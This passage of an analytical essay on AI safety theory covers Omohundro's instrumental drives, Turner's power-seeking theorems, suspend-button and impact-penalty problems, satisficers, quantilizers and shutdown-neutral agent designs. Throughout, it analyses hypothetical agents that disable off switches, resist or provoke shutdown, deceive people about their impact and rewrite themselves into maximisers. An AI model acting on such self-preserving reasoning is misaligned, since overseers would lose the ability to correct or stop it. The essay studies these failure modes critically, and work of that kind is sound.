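- **Protect its goal.** If it let someone turn it into a draughts player, it would play less chess. It therefore has reason to state its goal clearly and guard it from change.
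- **Resist being switched off.** A robot that is off plays no chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends.
- **Acquire resources.** Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, and a chess goal gives the robot no reason to care who had them before.

A simple calculation illustrates the argument about the off switch. Suppose a robot gets one point per game and has time for 1,000 more. There is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off before it plays any of them, and disabling the switch would take as long as one game. The robot expects 990 points if it leaves the switch alone and 999 if it disables it, so it would disable the switch even if it had no fear of death. If the chance of a shutdown were only 1 in 2,000, it would leave the switch alone, because it would then expect 999.5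 points by doing so.

The incentive to resist shutdown therefore depends on the odds and drawbacks, and on what the robot knows about and can do. Ordinary chess programs became better than any human without ever resisting shutdown. They only compare legal chess moves, which don't include disabling a switch. Omohundro's robot would need some way to reach its off switch and a model of the world that includes it.

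A utility maximiser has reason to resist shutdown only if the shutdown would make its goal less likely to be achieved. In the MIRI talk, a robot whose goal is to keep a cauldron full builds other robots to do the job in case something happens to it. It might then let someone turn it off, because the other robots can take over. Designers who checked only whether the robot protected itself would miss that the others could still pursue its goal.

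Omohundro himself described exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. An agent might change its utility function if the function rewarded it for doing so. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals so that they would believe its threats, an example Omohundro credits to another researcher, Carl Shulman. Omohundro also noted that a robot told to maximise the number in its internal register of games won could increase the number without winning any games. To avoid that, the designers would have to define the goal by what happens in the world.

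He thought his argument applied whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or something else. But he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so his argument covers Loosemore's swarm only if the swarm also acts that way.

### The theorem about optimal policies

Some critics thought that Omohundro and others had projected human ambitions onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a mathematical argument that does not rely on psychology.

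They use a Markov decision process, a standard model made up of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the reward one step ahead counts, and at 1 a policy is judged by its average reward over the very long run.

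Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to an end state, A, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to a hub, from which it can choose one of three other end states, B, C or D. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, and three of them are reached through the hub, so going right is best three times in four.

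The result does not depend on random rewards. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the highest lies behind the hub in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues' proof rearranges rewards in this way. Whenever an assignment makes A the best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best, so each assignment that favours left has a partner that favours right. The assignments that make C or D the best also favour right, and they have no partner on the left. The general theorem applies wherever the long-run possibilities on one side contain a copy of those on the other, under some conditions on how the two sets overlap.

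They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average is taken over many reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control its current state, and the fraction in front converts the total to an amount per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Another distribution could change the hub's power, but the hub would still be the better choice three times in four.

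The same reasoning applies to shutdown if being off counts as an end state like A. If the agent could end up in any of 1,000 other states, and the rewards are again independent, being off is best for only about one reward function in 1,001. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game that ends when a ghost catches the player. Staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so it is best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

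This result is much firmer than Omohundro's informal argument, but narrower. It covers far-sighted agents in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent in the example would compare only the rewards of A and the hub, and would go right half the time. The long-run result concerns where the agent ends up, not the route it takes. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

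The word "most" also needs care, because the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, but designers do not choose among them at random. If they know they want outcome A, they can reward it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that avoids the bad kind of power-seeking. This is plausible, given how easily the hospital's designers went wrong, but the theorem cannot prove it because it is a claim about designers.

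### Will capable agents be maximisers?

Omohundro assumes that his chess robot pursues its goal, and Turner and colleagues assume the same of their agents. The coherence argument is supposed to show that capable agents will be maximisers whatever their designers intended.

It starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between gambles, and set four conditions on its preferences:

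| Axiom | In plain words | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | It cannot compare them at all |
| **Transitivity** | If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z | Its preferences go round in a circle |
| **Independence** | If it prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z does not change that | It takes the certain million, but changes its mind when a coin toss halves both chances |
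| **Continuity** | If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, a gamble on X with a small enough risk of Z still beats Y, and one with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y | It refuses any risk of death, however tiny, in return for a dollar |

An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ranks gambles as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. If it violates any of them, no utility function represents its preferences in this way.

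The coherence argument relies on exploitation to show that an agent must satisfy the axioms, since the theorem itself does not show this. Omohundro describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy, and never be better off by its own standards. He argues that business rivals and natural selection remove weaknesses of this kind, but only when somebody is already exploiting them. A self-improving AI could look for every possible weakness in itself and remove all those that took little enough effort to fix, so it would end up behaving like a maximiser.

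This argument works well against circular preferences but less well against incomplete ones. Suppose an agent cannot rank a job in Rome against one in Lisbon, even if the Rome job pays slightly more. Someone might get it to swap the better-paid Rome job for the Lisbon one, and then the Lisbon job for the same Rome job at the lower salary, so that it loses money and gains nothing. But an agent that knows what offers are coming can protect itself by never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. This rule never makes it act against its preferences, and they remain incomplete, so the agent is safe from this trick without becoming a maximiser.

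### Shah's objection and the replies

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power theorem, has a different objection, which applies even if every capable agent satisfies the axioms. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets it out before arguing against it. Take a robot that does nothing except twitch on the floor. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the robot's next action, and define

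$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is what the robot in fact does after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The twitching robot maximises this function perfectly. The same construction works for any behaviour, as it did for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent that does nothing. So knowing only that an AI maximises some utility function tells us nothing about what it will do. Most behaviour does not threaten humanity, so a description that fits all behaviour cannot show that an AI is dangerous.

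The trick works because the axioms do not limit what an agent may care about. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An observer who assumes that only the traveller's final location matters will think the money was wasted, overlooking the holiday it paid for.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace describes such a connection. She agrees that a coherent agent could twitch forever, but thinks the likelihood of such agents matters more. She also notes that the coherence argument applies to an agent's real preferences, however an observer might interpret its behaviour.

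Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Shah's construction gives a utility function that this sequence of choices maximises. But suppose the mechanism inside the assistant actually favours gym access and saving money, but weighs them differently from one offer to the next. Then the assistant, its makers and its owner all have a reason to correct the inconsistency, and doing so will change its behaviour.

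Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with much the same preferences as before, but with fewer conflicts between them. If an agent would sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on a fixed rate of, say, twelve. It is very unlikely to develop a strong desire for one exact sequence of trades. Since it no longer works against itself, it will pursue its goals more effectively. She offers this as a guess, and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure to make such corrections is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make the inconsistent choices in the table above. An AI with nothing resembling preferences might not be under this pressure at all.

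Another reply is that training should weed out agents that care only about performing an exact sequence of twitches. Developers usually score an AI on its results, and an agent that wastes effort going in circles will score badly. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about results, but it comes from how people build AI, not from the axioms.

Shah is right about the logic, but as Grace points out, the logic does not settle what to expect. The coherence argument also needs the premise that the agent cares about outcomes in the world. Turner and colleagues build a similar premise into their model by attaching rewards to states. If their agent were rewarded for turning left instead, the three end states behind the hub would be of no use to it.

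### What optimal agents leave out

Developers train a network until its behaviour is good enough to be useful, rather than choosing a reward function and calculating the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues say that in complex environments even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to apply to such policies too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theorem to policies within a small margin of optimal. Neither work derives what a training process will produce.

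An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who want many other things. Developers can score only a finite number of examples, and a network may generalise from them in ways that no human would.

The three-in-four figure is a share of reward functions, not the probability that a trained agent will go to the hub. If nine in ten agents produced by a training method wanted state A, only one in ten would go to the hub, and the theorem would still be true. Finding out which goals training tends to produce requires experiments on trained systems.

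### What could be done on paper

Omohundro made his predictions in a talk in March 2008, long before developers had systems that could plan ways to avoid being switched off. He could do so that early because he needed to know only that the agent had a goal and chose actions to achieve it. Critics could then dispute each step of his argument, as Shah did, and experimenters knew what to look for.

Theorists could also test repairs without building anything. The MIRI talk covers several for the cauldron robot. One is to subtract a penalty from the robot's utility for its impact on the world, so that it fills the cauldron and changes as little else as possible. Designers might measure impact by counting the things an action disturbs. That could work until the robot learned about gravity and realised that moving any object has a slight effect on every other object. Every action would then get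 the same penalty, so the penalty would no longer influence the robot's choices.

Designers could instead measure how far each variable $x_i$ ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing:

$$\text{Impact}(a) = \sum_i \lVert x_i^{a} - x_i^{\varnothing} \rVert$$

Here $x_i^{a}$ is the variable's value after action $a$, and $x_i^{\varnothing}$ its value after no action. Yudkowsky finds several problems with this. A robot that cured a patient's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. Weather is so sensitive that any action might completely change next year's, so the robot might as well rearrange the atmosphere as it likes. It might also trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

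A suspend button is just as difficult. Suppose the robot gets a utility of 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for shutting down safely once someone presses it. If it has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron and a 99.9% chance of shutting down safely, it will try to get someone to press the button. If its chance of shutting down safely is only 90%, it will try to stop people from pressing it.

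The obvious remedy is for designers to make the two cases equally attractive by adding a correction $\theta$ to the utility of being suspended. The correction equals the best expected utility from the cauldron minus the best expected utility from suspension. With the figures above, $\theta$ is 0.95 − 0.999 = −0.049, and both cases are worth 0.95. Now suppose the robot damages the button's wiring, so that its best chance of suspending properly is 20%. The correction rises to 0.75, and the suspended case is still worth 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95. The robot loses nothing by breaking the button, and Yudkowsky reports that the robot acts as though nobody will ever press the button.

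A third attempt is to find a policy that is optimal given how likely that policy makes a button press. Often no such policy exists. An amended version always has solutions, but they are strange. Yudkowsky described the problem as open when he gave the talk.

All these repairs sound reasonable, and a designer might well have put one into a real machine and seen it work while the machine was weak. Critics needed only some algebra to find the faults because the robot's utility function and its rule for choosing actions were both written down. They had no comparable description of Loosemore's swarm.

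## Checking whether the alternatives escape those failures

Critics can check a written decision rule in the same way even if it does not maximise. Researchers have specified several non-maximising designs precisely enough to check. The simplest is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold.

### Satisficers

Suppose the hospital's designers ask for at least 60 of the 100 units to go on equipment, instead of as many as possible. The agent may choose any $a$ from 60 to 100. At 60, the true value is √(60 × 40) = 49.0, which is close to the best possible. At 100, the maximiser's choice, it is zero. If the agent picks uniformly from the acceptable range, the true value averages 36.7, which is far better than zero but slightly worse than the average of 39.3 from a completely random split.

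The description of a satisficer does not determine which acceptable split it will choose. If it searches upwards from zero, it stops at 60 and delivers 49.0. If it searches downwards from 100, it stops immediately and delivers nothing. Both agents satisfice perfectly, and their results differ only because of the search order, which the designers may never have thought about.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2015. He imagined a satisficer that has only to make one paperclip, which it can do by pressing a button. It could just press the button, or it could first send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Armstrong pointed out that nothing in the definition of a satisficer requires it to do only the minimum, though people imagine it will. Designers who want that behaviour have to define it and add it.

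Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a self-improving satisficer may well rewrite itself as a maximiser, since that is one of the options it would find acceptable. A maximiser of some utility function can expect at least as much of that utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if any strategy would reach the satisficer's threshold, becoming a maximiser would reach it too, and the new maximiser can then find the strategy. When the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier than working out the strategy first.

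A commenter supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally is a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss, and if she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target, so her expected winnings before the toss are only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the ten, and her expected winnings rise to nine.

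Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed that it doesn't need to, but it has no reason not to either, since both courses meet the target. So his argument better supports "may" than the "want" in his title. Another objection was that an agent choosing its whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite itself. That is true, but such an agent already behaves like a maximiser in Sally's situation.

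Designers could try putting the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The agent would still be a maximiser and, like the cauldron robot, would have trouble stopping. Armstrong expects it to count its paperclips obsessively.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a design that limits how unusual an agent's choices can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a skilled human trader, would take each action. It then does the following:

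1. Rank the actions by their expected utility under the proxy objective.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until together they make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With $q = 0.1$, the agent picks from the top tenth of what the trader might do. With $q = 1$, it imitates the trader, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions the trader might take.

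The safety claim follows from the last two steps. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability of taking it. The kept actions had a total probability of $q$, and rescaling them to a total of 1 multiplies each by $1/q$. (An action on the boundary may be only partly kept, which makes its share smaller.) The rest drop to zero. So no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

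$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any harm the action does, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. If the trader has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the catastrophe is or writes down a formula for $c$. A maximiser has no such limit. If the catastrophic action has the highest score, the maximiser takes it every time, however rarely a human would.

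### Where the bound gives out

The limit of one in 10,000 applies to a single decision. If the agent makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with the maximum risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. For the human trader, it would be about 1%.

The bound weakens faster if a catastrophe takes several steps. Suppose it requires three particular actions in a row, each of which the trader takes one time in a hundred, so that the trader would complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If each action also ranks highest on the proxy at its step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that chooses afresh at every step takes all three with certainty. It raises the probability of each action by a factor of only a hundred, but it raises the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of a million.

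Designers can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once, over complete plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets up its multi-step problems this way, treating a whole policy as one action. But designers then need a base distribution over whole plans, and the agent can't do much better than a person's best plan out of a hundred. Making the agent more capable means lowering $q$, which raises the limit on harm in proportion to $1/q$.

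Everything also depends on the base distribution. If the trader has a one in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe, then with $q = 0.01$ the limit is 200%, which rules out nothing. The hospital shows how much difference the base can make:

| How the agent chooses the split | Equipment, $a$ | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the proxy | 100 | 0 |
| Top tenth of a base uniform from 0 to 100 | 90 to 100 | 20.4 |
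| Accepts 60 or more, chosen uniformly | 60 to 100 | 36.7 |
| Picks any split at random | 0 to 100 | 39.3 |
| Top tenth of a base uniform from 40 to 60 | 58 to 60 | 49.2 |

The last row shows the result if experienced managers, who never stray far from an even split, supply the base distribution. The proxy is just as bad and the agent still picks the top tenth as ranked by it, but it loses hardly any value. With a base that covers every possible split, the same algorithm does worse than choosing at random.

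Carey points out that a quantilizer's guarantee also depends on what the designers left out of the reward. He splits an agent's true performance into the proxy reward it is given and a hidden remainder. If the remainder can only be harmful, as in the derivation above, no other strategy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it can also be beneficial without limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and only plain imitation keeps one. Suppose half of the demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. They look harmless because these effects average zero. But if the harmful ones score higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ selects exactly those.

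Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but its proxy reward was its distance to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball player was meant to get a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

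The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in every game. Compared with imitation, one with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas his were neural networks trained on a sample of human play. In a comment on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, one writer says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

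### Decision rules that designers can redirect

Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorem covered only optimal agents, which left open whether satisficers and quantilizers also tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many of them do. They argue that the tendency arises because designers can redirect the agent by changing a setting such as its utility function.

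The definition of retargetability compares a small set of outcomes, $A$, with a larger set, $B$. A decision rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever a setting makes the agent favour $A$, some rearrangement of that setting makes it favour $B$. If each setting that favours $A$ has $n$ such rearrangements, and no two rearrangements produce the same new setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. An agent that always picks the same outcome, whatever its utility function, is not retargetable.

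In the hub example, a satisficer picks at random from the end states whose reward meets its threshold, then goes wherever it must to reach the one it picked. With end state A on the left and B, C and D on the right, the 24 assignments of the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 1 work out as follows:

| Threshold | Rewards it accepts | Assignments favouring right | Even | Favouring left | Average chance of going right |
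|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 10, 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 10, 5, 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |

With a threshold of 7 the satisficer acts like a maximiser. Lowering the threshold makes it less extreme, but it still goes right three times in four on average.

An agent that picked an end state at random would also go right three times in four, because three of the four end states are there. Turner and Tadepalli prove that using the rewards does not remove this tendency if the agent's rule depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Such rules include minimising utility, choosing by Boltzmann rationality, and taking the best of a few random draws. The result also holds for every set of four rewards separately. A cleverer rule of this kind will not remove the tendency if the designer does not control which end state gets which reward.

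Blindly picking a direction at the first step would give only one in two. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. The tendency requires an agent that can choose a distant outcome and reach it, so a weak agent may look safe because it can't. In their example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN failed to get its player out of the first room, so no reward for treasure in other rooms could redirect it there. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks.

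Their result covers a quantilizer only if its base distribution is uniform. Suppose the base distribution instead gives A a probability of 97% and B, C and D 1% each. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ then goes right at most 6% of the time, whatever the rewards, and 3% on average. It escapes because its choice depends on what the trusted source usually does as well as on expected utility. Imitation escapes because its choice also depends on what the trusted source does.

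*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a later project on agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. In the simplest version, the agent makes the expected value of some variable equal a given number. In the hospital example, it might aim for an expected 60 units of equipment. It could choose exactly 60, for a true value of 49.0. It could also toss a coin between 20 and 100, which gives the same expected amount of equipment but an average true value of only 20. Such agents need additional safety criteria for choosing between plans that hit the target, and their safety would depend mostly on those criteria.

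### How much the counting proves

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether any of these counts supports the prediction of disaster. He criticises the original theorem and expects many of his objections to apply to its extensions. One objection is that an agent can find power useful without seeking it by every available means. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems do not show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

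Thorstad has a clever objection to how the theorem counts states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. In the hub example, splitting A into nine such end states would put nine of the twelve on the left, and the theorem would then favour going left three times in four. If real agents would behave that way, designers could easily fix the problem by adding harmless end states. If agents would instead treat all nine as much the same, which Thorstad finds more plausible, then the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

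This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the three-in-four figure as a forecast. But it doesn't favour satisficers over maximisers, because it weakens the case against both equally. Turner and Tadepalli also don't claim to have proved that developers will build dangerous agents. They list cases where their results give no cause for concern, such as agents that share human interests and agents that nobody can retarget.

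### Agents with gaps in their preferences

An agent can also fail to be a maximiser because it does not rank some pairs of options at all, like the job-seeker who could not compare Rome with Lisbon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to stop agents from resisting shutdown. His agent would prefer one future to another only if it stays switched on for the same length of time in both. If it would be shut down at noon either way, it would prefer winning ten games before then to winning five, but it would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight.

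The robot with time for 1,000 games faces a 1% chance of an immediate shutdown. If tampering with the switch takes as long as one game and cuts that chance to 0.1%, a maximiser would tamper. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. If the shutdown comes immediately, the agent scores nothing either way. If there is no shutdown, it scores 1,000 by leaving the switch alone and 999 by tampering. Tampering is worse in one case and better in neither, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

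If an agent has a gap in its preferences between a short life and a long one, adding a small bonus to one of them does not make the agent prefer it. An agent that was indifferent, valuing the two exactly equally, would prefer whichever came with the bonus, and would then have a reason to influence when it is switched off.

In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small simulated grids, where an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. They reduced the reward whenever an agent kept choosing the same shutdown time. The agents learned to vary the time more or less at random, and they collected coins effectively whichever time they chose.

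The main objection is that this behaviour may not carry over to more capable agents. An agent with the right gap would choose at random between two lengths on a grid, but so would an agent that had merely learned to vary its choices during training. Even a real gap might not last, if Grace is right that agents tend to remove inconsistencies that get in their way. The proposal is also narrow by design, and gives an agent no reason to avoid doing harm while it is switched on.

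### Tools with a limited scope

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that a rational agent must maximise one utility function. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a particular job. A system might rank translations of a sentence, and rank routes for a delivery van, without comparing a better translation with a faster route, so no single utility function would describe its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people judge each tool by standards suited to its task, and they imagine many such systems serving different purposes instead of one powerful system that serves everyone.

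A narrow scope protects people in the same way the 20-unit limit did in the hospital. A routing tool that can only propose routes, like a chess program, may do little damage outside its job however hard it maximises. So a tool's safety may come more from the small set of actions it can take than from its lack of a single utility function.

But people want systems to do broader jobs. A firm with a translation tool and a routing tool will soon want a system that runs the whole delivery business, and that system will have to make trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different standard for assistants this broad, the ideal of a good assistant. That ideal is reasonable, but checking whether a system meets it is much harder than checking whether a routing tool can do anything besides propose routes.

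### What the safety claims rest on

None of these designs is safe merely because it doesn't maximise. The quantilizer and Thornley's agent have a stronger claim to safety than the satisficer because of specific features of their designs. People can derive each claim from the design's description, find the assumption it depends on, and ask whether a real system would meet it.

Loosemore's swarm of weak constraints does not maximise either, but it has no comparable derivation. If its constraints came from ordinary human behaviour and kept it close to that behaviour, it might resemble the quantilizer whose base distribution came from experienced managers. It might equally resemble the satisficer that searches downwards from 100. Its designers could probably redirect it to new tasks, since a useful system has to be flexible, and it might then have the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe.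 Nobody can tell from Loosemore's description which of these is true.

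## Weighing failures that nobody has identified

A developer sometimes has to choose between designs before anyone has analysed them all. One design may have proven faults while another has none on record. To compare them, the developer needs to estimate the harm from undiscovered faults in both.

### What a fruitless search is worth

Suppose an analysable design and an opaque one each have a 50% chance of a fatal flaw before anyone looks. If a flaw exists, a search would find it 80% of the time in the analysable design, but the same effort would find it only 10% of the time in the opaque one. Reviewers search both designs and find nothing.

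Imagine 1,000 designs of each type. Of the analysable ones, 500 have a flaw, and the reviewers miss it in 100. They also find nothing in the 500 without a flaw, so 600 designs pass and 100 of those are fatally flawed. Of the opaque designs, the reviewers miss the flaw in 450, so 950 pass and 450 of those are flawed. If $p$ is the initial chance of a flaw and $d$ is the chance that the search would find it, then

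$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

This is 0.10/0.60, or 17%, for the analysable design and 0.45/0.95, or 47%, for the opaque one. The reviewers can truthfully report the same result for both, but it should reassure people far more about the analysable design. The opaque design is "not known deadly", as Loosemore's critic put it, but it is almost as likely to be deadly as it was before the review.

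Further searches help if they are independent. If a second search also found nothing, the chance that the analysable design has a flaw would fall from 17% to 4%. The opaque design would need about fifteen such searches to reach 17%, and these may not be independent, because reviewers who use the same methods will tend to miss the same flaws.

This doesn't show that the opaque design is more dangerous. If its estimate had started at 15%, the search would have lowered it to 14%, slightly below the analysable design. People can use the calculation to work out how far to move from their starting estimate, but they need some other basis for choosing that estimate.

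### Why well-studied designs have longer lists of flaws

Suppose both designs have ten flaws, and reviewers find eight in the design that is easier to study but only one in the other. Anyone who simply compares the number of known flaws will choose the design that is harder to study.

Cryptographers have a lot of experience with this mistake. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999), describes a client with no training who wanted his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis the client had paid for, and he was happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off, because he now had a cipher that was not obviously flawed and a written analysis to show buyers.

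The formula shows that those 40 hours gave little evidence that the cipher is secure. Suppose the three failures suggest a 90% chance that the client's next attempt has a serious flaw, and that 40 hours of work would expose such a flaw 70% of the time. If the work exposes no flaw, the chance that the cipher has one is still 73%.

Designers are especially poor judges of their own work. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can create a cipher that he himself can't break, and that the only way to show that nobody else can break it is to have the best cryptographers attack it for years. A reader's comment there quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, he says, he invented a scheme that he thought was brilliant, and he later found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking. In *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, Schneier (2015)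 reports a more serious case, in which researchers needed only 13 queries to break part of a protocol for electricity grids.

Surviving years of attack does not prove that a system is secure. The US standards agency NIST has run a public competition since 2016 for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. One entry, SIKE, survived three rounds and reached the fourth in July 2022. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) records that researchers then broke SIKE, and that its own submitters recommended that people stop using it. NIST also distinguished between entries that remained unbroken, and had more confidence in HQC than in BIKE.

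Cryptographers prefer ciphers that have survived attack. That preference favours an agent design that analysts have attacked, repaired and then failed to break again. It does not favour a maximiser, which failed in Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's examples and is more like a cipher that everybody knows how to break. It also gives no support to a design that nobody knows how to attack.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

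A design that analysts have declared safe has an unknown risk too, since they may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for this. Let $C$ be the catastrophe and $S$ the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + \big(1 - P(S)\big)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

A safety report gives only $P(C \mid S)$, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors imagine a report that puts this at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

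One chance in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts, where staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time despite having strong reasons to be careful.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that its chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The physicists had in fact made a mistake by treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety,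 although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument still put the risk very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure from a physicist, who spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify taking such a number at face value.

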